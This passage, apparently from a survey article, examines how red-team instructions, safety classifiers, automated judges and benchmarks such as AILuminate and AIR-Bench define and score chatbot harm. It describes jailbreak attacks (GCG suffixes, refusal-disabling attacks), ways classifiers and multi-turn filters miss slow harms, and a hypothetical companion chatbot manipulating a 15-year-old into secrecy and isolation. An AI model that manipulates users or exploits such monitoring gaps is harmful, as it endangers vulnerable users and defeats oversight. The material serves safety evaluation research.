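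There are reasons to doubt that the definitions caused the drop. Only two of the five original templates, those from Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, defined harm. Despite the thousands of attacks, the comparison is therefore between two documents and three others that differ in many ways. Testers using Meta's template were also told to avoid clearly offensive wording and to keep messages under about 30 words. Some of the resulting opening prompts for psychological harm were just "I'm so anxious" or "mental health". A chatbot is very unlikely to answer these harmfully, and the rules about length and wording explain the prompts at least as well as the definitions do.

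The labels are also imperfect, because some of the instructions in the group without definitions had one. The researchers recorded whether the *original* template defined harm, but the model that rewrote the templates received a definition of the target harm every time. One rewrite of Anthropic's instructions, which count as having no definition, defines copyright harm as "the misuse or abuse" of intellectual property.

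Repeating the experiment with a stronger model gave mixed results. When a proprietary frontier model was the target, definitions were still associated with fewer successful attacks. When a frontier model wrote the attacks, the effect of definitions was no longer significant (p = 0.18). It became highly significant after the researchers removed the term that accounts for other differences between templates, but without that term the analysis can't separate the effect of definitions from those differences. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the templates with definitions may have been less effective for other reasons, and that definitions might otherwise help.

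Attack success rate is a poor measure of how well a definition of harm leads red-teamers to different kinds of harm. For example, one team might succeed in 20 of 100 attempts, all producing insults. Another might succeed in 15 of 100, with three each producing insults, weapons advice, leaked personal data, bad medical advice and requests for secrecy. The first team has the higher success rate but has found only one kind of harm, while the second has found five. Wan and colleagues found that 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed reported attack success rates, while only 11 evaluated the diversity of attacks, which is not quite the same as the diversity of harms.

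The success rates in the experiment do not reliably show which harm a tester found. Some of the prompts generated for autonomy harm were about making illegal drugs, and one was a request to explain climate change. Gray Swan's template, which came from a cybersecurity exercise, turned physical harm into checks on roof hatches and electrical rooms. Automated judges also often disagree about what counts as a success.

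The experiment shows that wording changes how often attacks succeed, but it does not count the harms that each set of instructions missed. A better test would add a definition to a template and change nothing else, then have people sort the successful attacks by type of harm. It would also need human testers, since language models generated all of the attacks in this experiment, and Anthropic's crowdworkers found many problems that nobody had listed.

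### When an attempt ends

Most red-team attempts are short. Anthropic asked its workers for four turns on a single topic, and most conversations lasted between one and four. In the interview study, 19 of the 22 practitioners worked with single-turn prompts. In some of the competitions Feffer and colleagues reviewed, a submission scored zero if it took more than a set number of turns. This rule rewards efficiency but penalizes anyone who looks for a harm that develops slowly.

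Many exercises also stop at the first success. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call current red teaming "elicitation-centric", because an exercise ends once harmful content appears and nobody finds out what a user could do with it. They would rather measure "harmful capability uplift", which is how much more harm a person can do with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Their proposed measure is a ratio:

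U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it)

If people with a search engine score 20 out of 100 on a task and people who also have the model score 50, U is the second score divided by the first, or 2.5. A red team cannot calculate U from a transcript of a successful attack, because the transcript has no comparison group and ends before anyone has used the answer.

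Vaccaro and colleagues are concerned with users who harm others, but much of their criticism also applies to harm to the user. In the example of the 15-year-old, if the red team's definition of harm includes isolation and secrecy, the attempt ends at the first such response, and the team records one success instead of all nine violations. If the definition leaves them out, the attempt runs until the turn limit, and the team records a failure. Neither result shows whether the teenager has stopped seeing friends.

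Stopping early is sensible for content harm. Once a model has produced working instructions for a weapon, continuing the conversation adds little, costs money, and exposes testers to more unpleasant material. For interaction harm, a team could continue after the first bad response and count how often the behavior recurs, though measuring the behavior's effect on real users would still need a separate study.

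### What reaches the report

Readers of the results usually see much less than the testers did. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many companies run their exercises in private and publish only a short summary in a system card, the document a developer releases alongside a model. Feffer and colleagues found that some teams publish their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

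A low count of reported harms is hard to interpret without the red-team instructions. If a system card reports few problems with psychological harm, the model may be safe, or the testers may have looked only for advice on self-injury. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise cannot certify that a model is free of harms its instructions never covered. If publishing the exact instructions would be risky, they recommend describing them along their thirteen dimensions, so that readers would at least know whether anyone had defined harm and which risks the testers had looked for.

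## How label sets shape safety classifiers and automated judges

Developers often use red-team findings to train safety classifiers, which can check far more conversations than people could read. Llama Guard, a language model from Meta, began this way. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started with conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced in 2022. They kept only the first user message from each conversation, had a Meta model write new replies, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label the results. Anthropic's loose instructions therefore influenced what Llama Guard can detect, and the labeled data excluded anything that had developed over several turns.

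### From a policy to a set of labels

To build a classifier, a team first turns its policy into a list of classes and writes guidelines on where each one begins. Llama Guard started with six classes: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The guidelines can matter as much as the list. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, for example, any reply to a user who hints at suicide is unsafe if it lacks a link to health resources, even if the reply is supportive. Inan and colleagues called the list a sample and did not intend it to cover every risk.

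*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation tool. When the instructions were vague, annotators fell back on their own judgment, and their inconsistent labels confused the model. The company held regular sessions on cases where annotators and auditors disagreed, and used them to add examples and sharpen the definitions. This makes labels more reliable, but it also leaves less room for an annotator's own sense that something is wrong, which is one way an unlisted harm might have come to light.

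The team also has to find examples to label, which is difficult because most harms are rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm. Markov and colleagues therefore picked some conversations at random, some that the current classifier scored highly in a category, and some that it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. This method found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random selection. But annotators can see an unlisted harm that scores low in every category only if it appears in the random sample, and they have no label for it. OpenAI's audits had the same limit, because auditors drew their samples category by category.

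Some label sets include a catch-all label. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of posts on the social network Bluesky, uses "other-unsafe" for posts that break the policy but fit no other label. Annotators can use it for an unexpected harm only if the policy already forbids that harm.

### What training does with an unlisted harm

A common design gives the classifier one output for each of K categories. For a given example, the label yₖ is 1 if the example violates category k and 0 if it does not, and pₖ is the probability that the classifier assigns to a violation. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the multi-label cross-entropy loss:

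L = −Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

Suppose the training data include a chatbot asking a child to keep their chats secret, and no category covers this. Every yₖ is then 0, the first term disappears, and the loss becomes:

L = −Σₖ log(1 − pₖ)

This loss is lowest when every pₖ is 0. If the classifier gives the request a 0.6 probability of being harassment, that output adds 0.92 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Lowering the probability to 0.05 reduces the added loss to 0.05. Each pₖ comes from a raw score, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is pₖ − yₖ. When yₖ is 0, the slope is always positive, so every training step on this example pushes the score down. Because the request has the same labels as a cake recipe, training teaches the classifier to pass both.

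Llama Guard receives a list of harm categories in its prompt and writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. Inan and colleagues at Meta deliberately trained it to judge only by the listed categories. For some harmful examples, they deleted the violated categories from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". This is sensible for a tool that customers can adapt, because a company that permits talk of alcohol can remove that category. But it also means that the model was trained to treat any harm missing from the list as safe.

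The last step is to choose a threshold. When a classifier gives a probability for each category, Inan and colleagues use the highest one as its overall score, and the classifier flags the example if that score exceeds the threshold. Meta's model card for the later *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes applying a threshold to the probability of the first word of the model's output. A lower threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms. Lowering it works poorly when a category is missing, because training has pushed the scores for unlisted harms down to the level of ordinary conversation.

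### Reported recall and true recall

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 harmful conversations, of which 700 fall under its listed categories.

| Harmful conversations | Number | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a listed category | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Outside every category | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 68% |

If the developers build the test set from the same categories as the training set, it will contain only conversations like those in the first row, and they will report a recall of 95%. Developers commonly build test sets this way. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), for example, says that the Llama Guard models were trained and evaluated within a single taxonomy. The 95% is correct for listed harms, but a reader could easily mistake it for the recall on all harms, which is 68%.

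The coverage formula c × r assumed that a classifier catches nothing outside its categories. If it catches a share q of the unlisted harms, true recall is:

R = c × r + (1 − c) × q

If the classifier catches 5% of unlisted harms (q = 5%), R is 68%. If it generalized well enough to catch half of them, R would be 81.5%. How much a narrow label set lowers R therefore depends heavily on q, which developers rarely measure.

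### Eight judges, one set of responses

Researchers also use classifiers and other automated judges to score red-team attempts, and so adopt the definition of harm built into the judge. Wan and colleagues found that, of 76 red-teaming papers, 23 don't define harm and only 5 wrote their own definition. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the judging model to classify what was harmful. More than half of the 76 used a ready-made classifier, most often Llama Guard.

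Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by running eight judges on the same responses. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using an attack called GCG that adds an optimized string of characters to each request. One of the researchers labeled all 1,040 responses by hand and counted 48 as harmful. Six of the nine sets of results are below.

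| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with yes-or-no criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

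On the same 520 Llama 3 responses, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two judges also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier pointed to Llama 2 and OpenAI Moderation to Llama 3, while the human labels showed little difference. (The HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.)

Some of this comes directly from the label sets. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for things like fake news. Wan and colleagues also tried a toxic-language classifier but dropped it from the comparison. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 responses and none of the 48 harmful ones, because most of those gave dangerous instructions without toxic wording.

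Other gaps did not come from definitions. OpenAI Moderation evaluates the response without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 misinformation responses from Llama 3, although it uses no category list and only checks whether the response clearly does what the request asked. Another judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and its success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when only a score of 5 counted as a success, instead of 3 or more.

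The human labels are a weak standard because the same person wrote the labeling rule and applied it, with no second annotator. The rule required fake news to be plausible enough to cause harm, which a stricter annotator might not have required. Llama Guard 3 also ran without its usual category list, so its results may not reflect its normal performance. The judges still agreed on large differences. All eight rated a second attack, which disables a model's ability to refuse, at least 58 percentage points more successful than GCG. A reported gap of three points between two models is much more likely to change with the choice of judge.

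### Classifiers that read a policy

Llama Guard's list of harm categories has grown since 2023. Later versions follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that also publishes safety benchmarks. The *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card lists 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation, child sexual exploitation and elections. It still has no category for emotional dependence or manipulation.

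OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, instead classifies content using a policy that a company writes in ordinary language and supplies each time. *CourtGuard* (2026), for example, tested the model by placing detailed safety policies in the prompt's developer instructions and then adding the conversation to judge. A company that wants to cover requests for secrecy can add a paragraph to its policy without collecting thousands of labels and retraining the model.

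The two kinds of classifier differ less than this suggests, because Llama Guard also takes its categories from a prompt. Inan and colleagues reported some success in giving it new policies without further training. But Meta warns in its model card that a classifier is likely to do better on data that match the policy it was built on.

Reading a policy correctly is also hard. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with policies of increasing difficulty, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. The easiest policies contained about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the whole policy in invented terms that no model could have seen in training. An answer counted only if it named every broken rule and no others.

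| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

This is a strict standard, because the average conversation broke five to seven rules and a single mistake made the whole answer count as wrong. A company that only needs to know whether to block a reply would see better results. Still, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a practical problem, because sensible policies have exceptions. For example, a rule against asking children to keep secrets should probably allow for a surprise party. Checking one rule at a time recovers most of the loss, but requires running the model once for every rule.

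Newer classifiers that take a written policy as input are improving. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a fairly small model reached 89.3% accuracy on one test of user-written rules and 71.8% on another, DynaBench. Zhang and colleagues object that many of DynaBench's rules are like "Never use emojis". A model can get better at enforcing such rules without getting better at recognizing harm.

### Harms the classifier has not seen

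Some evidence suggests that q can be high. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen risk topics from a classifier's training data and tested it on prompts about those topics. On three of them, the classifier did about as well as a version trained on the full data. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2%. This may be because requests for help with different kinds of wrongdoing resemble one another, while a request to reproduce a song's lyrics looks innocent.

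The researchers left the unseen topics out of the training data. This makes their test easier for the classifier than the case in the loss calculation, where the unlisted harm is present with the label 0. A developer who trains on real conversations without a category for dependence will have examples of dependence labeled "safe", so q will probably be lower.

Harmful replies from companion chatbots are harder to detect because they are often kind. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that harm arose mostly when a companion warmly went along with a user's harmful beliefs, and much less from hostile replies. A classifier that has learned to associate harm with threats, slurs and criminal requests has little basis for flagging these warm replies.

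Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *CompanionSafe*, using 13 categories of harm from *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024). The earlier paper derived the categories from 35,390 excerpts of conversations with AI companions. Four concern the relationship itself: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. Liao and colleagues gave the categories to three existing classifiers and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. They then retrained Llama Guard 3 on labeled examples and tested it again.

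| Category | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Llama Guard 3, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 22.9 | 78.1 |
| Manipulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.2 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 0 | 11.5 | 76.4 |
| Average of all 13 categories and "safe" | 20.2 | 5.2 | 37.4 | 68.3 |

A zero means the classifier never correctly assigned the category, though it may have flagged some of the same replies for another reason. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a fixed policy format and was not built for this task, which partly explains its low scores. Supplying the new categories made Llama Guard 3 worse at separating safe from unsafe replies, while gpt-oss-safeguard improved.

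Retraining the same underlying model on labeled examples raised its score on control from 0 to 78, which is the best evidence here that label sets matter. However, the classifier remained poor at finding disregard and manipulation even with a definition and training examples. This also supports the rival explanation that some harms go unmeasured because they are hard to measure.

The improvement may be smaller in practice because language models wrote all the conversations and another language model labeled them, although its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample. When Liao and colleagues tested the retrained classifier on real conversations with the companion app Replika, it scored an average of 41.5, compared with 23.3 for the original.

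Those Replika conversations come from *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), which tested 20 general-purpose language models as judges, with written definitions of every category in their prompts. On sexual content, 19 of the 20 reached a precision of at least 80%, but on manipulation the best reached only 75%. Manipulation was rare in the data, which tends to lower precision, and the judges had to choose a single category even when control or verbal aggression might also have fitted. False alarms ranged from 3% of harmless conversations for one model to 90% for another, so a company could double its count of "harmful" conversations just by switching judges.

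### Long conversations

The length of test conversations also affects how much harm testers find. Liao and colleagues had ten chatbots play companions in simulated conversations of one, three, five or seven turns. The share of conversations that became unsafe rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. In 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first unsafe reply came after the first turn. The simulated users were instructed to apply pressure, so these rates will be higher than in ordinary use. Seven turns is also very short for a conversation with a companion chatbot.

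Some existing classifiers work well on multi-turn conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested two on human-written conversations, using a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. So conversation length is evidently not the main reason Qwen3Guard did so badly on relational harms.

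A classifier that judges each turn separately can miss a pattern that spans several turns. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studied five-turn conversations in which users sought an AI's help either to manipulate someone or to protect themselves from manipulation. Without a filter, four chatbots gave harmful help in 36% to 47% of conversations. When Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard or Google's ShieldGemma was applied turn by turn, the rate was still 23% to 45%. The researchers' own filter reduced it to between 0% and 5%, but it had two advantages: advance information about which users were the manipulators, and labels from the same source as the test.

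Their filter keeps a running total. If rₜ is the risk score of turn t, the total is:

cₜ = max(0, 0.85 × cₜ₋₁ + rₜ)

The filter triggers when one turn scores at least 5 or the running total reaches 6, and some severe labels trigger it immediately. Four turns in a row that each score 2 give totals of 2, 3.7, 5.1 and 6.4, so the filter triggers on the fourth, even though each turn is well below the single-turn limit. But the total also fades quickly. If a companion chatbot makes one worrying remark that scores 2 every 20 turns, and the other turns score 0, the total never rises much above 2. The 15-year-old's chatbot, with nine such remarks over several weeks, would probably never trigger the filter.

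*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, by Microsoft researchers (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), labels the chatbot's behavior instead of the harm. It defines eight behaviors that could plausibly lead to psychological harm and that a reader can identify in a single reply. These include claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake, and presenting itself as better than human relationships. A company can count such replies over time without declaring any one of them harmful.

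To train classifiers, Akpinar and colleagues collected 47,062 chatbot replies and had language models label nearly all of them for each of the eight behaviors. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive. The best system used a classifier that takes little compute to pick out likely cases and a language model to check them. On replies that a human annotator had labeled, it had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76. All the systems did worst on claims of emotion. Akpinar and colleagues left out prompts that asked for role-play because they wanted to measure the chatbot's own behavior, so the results are less informative about services where users talk to fictional characters.

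Their classifier would probably flag the six replies in which the chatbot told the 15-year-old that it alone understood them, because these replies present the chatbot as better than human relationships. The classifier would have no label for the three requests for secrecy. The closest label, encouraging privacy violations, means helping to spy on or expose another person.

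## How benchmarks turn harm categories into scores

The builders of a safety benchmark usually start from a taxonomy and write prompts for each category. Once a human or automated judge has marked the model's responses, they work out a failure rate for each category and average the rates into a total:

T = Σₖ wₖ fₖ, where fₖ = uₖ / nₖ

Here nₖ is the number of prompts in category k, uₖ is the number of violating responses to them, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. If the builders pool all the responses, each category's weight is its share of the prompts.

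A harm that is not on the list has no prompts, so its weight is zero and the model's behavior in that area does not affect T.

Suppose a benchmark has 12 categories with 1,000 prompts each, and a companion chatbot gives 50 violating responses, all about self-harm. Its overall violation rate is 50 out of 12,000, or 0.42%. The builders then add a thirteenth category for isolation and secrecy, also with 1,000 prompts, and the chatbot fails 600 of them. The overall rate rises to 650 out of 13,000, or 5%, though the chatbot has not changed. The first rate also obscures a problem in a category the benchmark already included, because averaging across 12 categories reduces a 5% failure rate on self-harm to 0.42%.

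### AILuminate: twelve hazards with equal weight

The industry consortium MLCommons runs one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the benchmark's twelve hazard categories in three groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
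| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual (harmful only in some settings) | Sexual content; specialized advice on health, law, finance or elections |

The official test has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories, so a reply that infringes copyright counts as much as instructions for making nerve gas. Half of the prompts imitate users who ask directly, and half imitate users who try a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

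A jury of several language models judges each response. MLCommons tuned the jury to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises more false alarms. A model's score is the percentage of its responses that the jury marks as violating. MLCommons grades the model by dividing this score by that of a reference system, the worse-scoring of the two best small open models. If the reference scores 1%, a model at 0.4% is "Very Good", one at 1.2% is "Good" and one at 3% is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, of 0.1%.

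MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety given the state of the art. A system safety engineer would instead ask how much risk people should accept. If every model had the same serious fault, the benchmark would still grade most of them "Good".

The list includes neither emotional dependence nor manipulation of the user. The category for child sexual exploitation requires sexual abuse. "Nonviolent crimes" includes psychological abuse, but the definition covers responses that enable or encourage someone to commit it. So the chatbot that told a 15-year-old to keep their chats secret would probably have no violations. An annotator who found those replies disturbing could not mark them as violations, because annotators must judge only by the policy.

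The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities, describes the taxonomy as focused on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions. That description fits the crime categories well, but not those for self-harm or sexual content.

MLCommons says on its website that its benchmark tests only a single prompt and response, so it covers only hazards that arise directly from the content of the response. It excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. Here the method of measurement determined the definition of harm, as the rival explanation predicts. The omissions can carry over to other benchmarks, since MLCommons has built a newer one for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) on the same taxonomy.

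### AIR-Bench: categories taken from laws and policies

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the categories in *AIR-Bench 2024* from legal and corporate documents. They objected that earlier benchmarks had taken theirs from previous papers, intuition or common sense. According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), the researchers read eight government policies and 16 company policies line by line and noted every risk mentioned. They grouped the resulting 314 specific categories into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four.

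Zeng and colleagues checked how many of the 45 broader categories three earlier benchmarks covered. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combined eight older benchmarks, covered 32. All three omitted automated decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan, although European, American and Chinese policies all mention them.

AIR-Bench tested for these decisions and found weaknesses that the older scores could not have shown, as OpenAI's first scores for emotional reliance had also done. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of requests overall, the joint highest of 22 models, but fewer than 20% of requests to make decisions about housing or employment. It is less clear that the model should have refused these requests, since a bank employee may have good reasons to ask for a first assessment.

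The two benchmarks can also score the same answer differently. Suppose a user asks about a drug dose, and the model gives a figure and advises checking with a doctor. AILuminate passes the answer because it includes a disclaimer, and its annotators do not check whether the dose is correct. AIR-Bench fails it because its scoring rule for high-risk advice gives zero to any response that contains the advice, even with a disclaimer. A developer could therefore improve the AILuminate score by adding disclaimers, but would have to make the model refuse to improve the AIR-Bench score.

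The structure of the AIR taxonomy affects the weights too. It pairs each type of privacy violation with each type of personal data, which produces 72 categories, and does the same for discrimination to produce 60. Together these make up 42% of the 314 categories. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category, so an average over all prompts would give privacy and discrimination a large share of the total, whether or not anyone had judged them the worst harms.

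A benchmark based on official documents also includes things that many people would not call harms. Some of AIR-Bench's categories come from Chinese rules against "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity". AIR-Bench counts a refusal in these categories as the safe response, although *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* acknowledges that enforcing some of these rules amounts to censorship.

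Even 314 categories can miss what a chatbot does to its own user. One AIR-Bench prompt asks for a guide to manipulating a teenager into trusting an adult with bad intentions. Two models complied, and between them recommended sharing secrets and telling the teenager the relationship was unique. These tactics are close to what the made-up companion chatbot does to the 15-year-old. AIR-Bench penalizes a model for explaining them to an adult, but it doesn't test whether the model would use them on a child.

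The source documents only partly explain this gap. The EU's AI Act addresses systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, which could well apply to a companion chatbot. The taxonomy puts this provision under "perpetuating harmful beliefs", a branch of hate and toxicity. AIR-Bench's designers also wanted every prompt to express a clearly risky intention, so that refusing would be correct. A lonely teenager who says hello has no risky intention, and a refusal would not help them.

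AIR-Bench is also dated, since it came before California's SB 243 and Washington's law on manipulative engagement techniques. Someone who rebuilt it today would probably find categories for secrecy and isolation in the Washington law and have to write prompts for them.

### Severity and prevalence

Most benchmarks count failures without measuring how severe or how common they are. In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a binary result such as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for their scale, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The rest rely on their developers' judgment or labels from a language model, or give no reason for their scale.

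The choice of harms is just as limited. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for predefined, known risks. Another 33 look for new forms of a risk that researchers already anticipate, such as an unfamiliar jailbreak. Five apply problems that are well understood elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests usually overlook. Only two look for risks that nobody has anticipated. Just 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they leave out, so readers often can't tell which harms have zero weight.

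Yu and colleagues propose an adjustment for how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply it to the AIR-Bench refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The last column below is recalculated from the inputs in their appendix.

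| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful replies per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,504 |

In the paper's main text, this table swaps the refusal rates and calibrated frequencies of violence and sexual content. It gives violence a refusal rate of 80.6% and a calibrated frequency of about 1.15%, but multiplying the row's non-refusal rate (19.4%) by its prevalence (0.79%) gives 0.15%. For sexual content it prints 0.12%, but the row's figures give 0.90%. Each printed result is correct only if the row uses the other category's prevalence. The appendix has the refusal rates and results the other way around, and there the arithmetic works. Sexual content therefore has the highest exposure, and the figure for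 violence is almost ten times lower.

The corrected figures support Yu and colleagues' main point even more clearly. Refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about four percentage points, but the expected number of harmful replies differs nearly tenfold. The estimates are still rough because WildChat's users may not resemble those of a companion service, and an ordinary query about sex is probably much milder than a prompt written to test a model's limits.

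Prevalence on its own can also mislead. Self-harm has the lowest figure in the table, but a bad reply could contribute to a death. If sₖ is the severity of a harmful reply and pₖ is the prevalence of that kind of request, a fuller measure of risk is:

R = Σₖ pₖ sₖ fₖ

With the figures above, a harmful reply about self-harm would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as one containing sexual content for the two categories to contribute equally to R. People could reasonably disagree about the severity ratio, but a benchmark that ignores severity in effect sets it to 1. An unlisted harm still contributes nothing, however common or severe it is, because nobody has measured its failure rate.

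Severity is hard to put into numbers. Yu and colleagues use copyright as an example because court awards put a dollar amount on the harm. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to jailbreak the model (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. For a service with 1,000 daily users, the expected cost is roughly $10,000 a year.

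Measuring severity by legal liability reintroduces the legal definition of harm. The method works for copyright because the law sets damages for infringement. But it would put the cost of a million lonelier users close to zero, because courts rarely compensate emotional distress alone.

Clinical scales are a better basis for scoring psychological harm. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They took severity from a four-level clinical assessment tool and converted the levels to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol.

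Nearly all of this difference comes from the number of users, since the estimates give ChatGPT a 59% share and Claude 3%. Dividing each burden by the estimated number of interactions gives 0.34 for the OpenAI model and 0.52 for Anthropic's, so the OpenAI model looks slightly better per interaction. The total would be more useful to a regulator deciding where to intervene first, and the figure per interaction to a parent choosing a chatbot. Neither figure is precise, because a language model did the grading and agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of just 30 items.

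### Single prompts and longer conversations

Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 (68%) test single-turn exchanges. If a tester posing as a child writes "Should I tell my mom about our chats?", a single reply is enough to show whether the chatbot asks for secrecy. The lack of a category for this behavior is a bigger obstacle to measuring it than the length of the test.

A single-prompt test misses repetition and behavior that starts late, and it may not be reliable even for the harms a benchmark lists. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A companion chatbot that keeps months of messages in its context could reach that length.

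Multi-turn tests solve part of this problem but create others. The simplest ones follow a script, so every model receives the same user messages. But scripted messages can't respond to the model's answers, and the conversation may stop making sense. A second language model can play the user instead. This makes the conversation more natural, but each tested model gets a different one, and its score depends partly on how the simulated user behaves.

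Longer tests also need a different scoring rule. If a conversation counts as a failure whenever any reply is harmful, and each reply independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, a 50-turn conversation has a 64% chance of failing, compared with 2% for a single-turn test. Readers could easily take the higher number to mean the model is worse.

Making a benchmark's conversations longer doesn't add a category of harm. If MLCommons extended AILuminate to 50 turns but kept its twelve hazards, a chatbot could discourage a teenager from seeing friends in every turn and still pass. Longer conversations did reveal more harm in *CompanionSafe*, but its judges also had categories for control and manipulation. Even with those categories, testing only the chatbot cannot establish whether users become dependent.

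### Why people keep using fixed benchmarks

Despite these gaps, a fixed benchmark makes models easier to compare than an open-ended search does. MLCommons defends AILuminate as "a consistent and repeatable test" that anyone can use to compare systems. Red teams' findings depend on their instructions, so it is hard to tell from two teams' reports which model is safer. The comparison is much fairer if both models answer the same 12,000 prompts and the same jury marks their answers.

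Benchmarks become more useful when they cover many models. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists results for 81 models on the same 400 harmful requests. Its *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* pages also cover 81 models each, the first with 100 blunt requests about severe harms and the second with 995 items taken from human red-teaming conversations. No organization could easily hire people to attack that many models with equal effort.

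Running the same prompts on each version of a model also lets outsiders notice changes they would otherwise struggle to see. Zeng and colleagues ran AIR-Bench on four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the categories that OpenAI's own policies cover, the average refusal rate fell from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest. OpenAI had also dropped military uses from its list of specified risks, and the later versions refused fewer than 10% of military requests.

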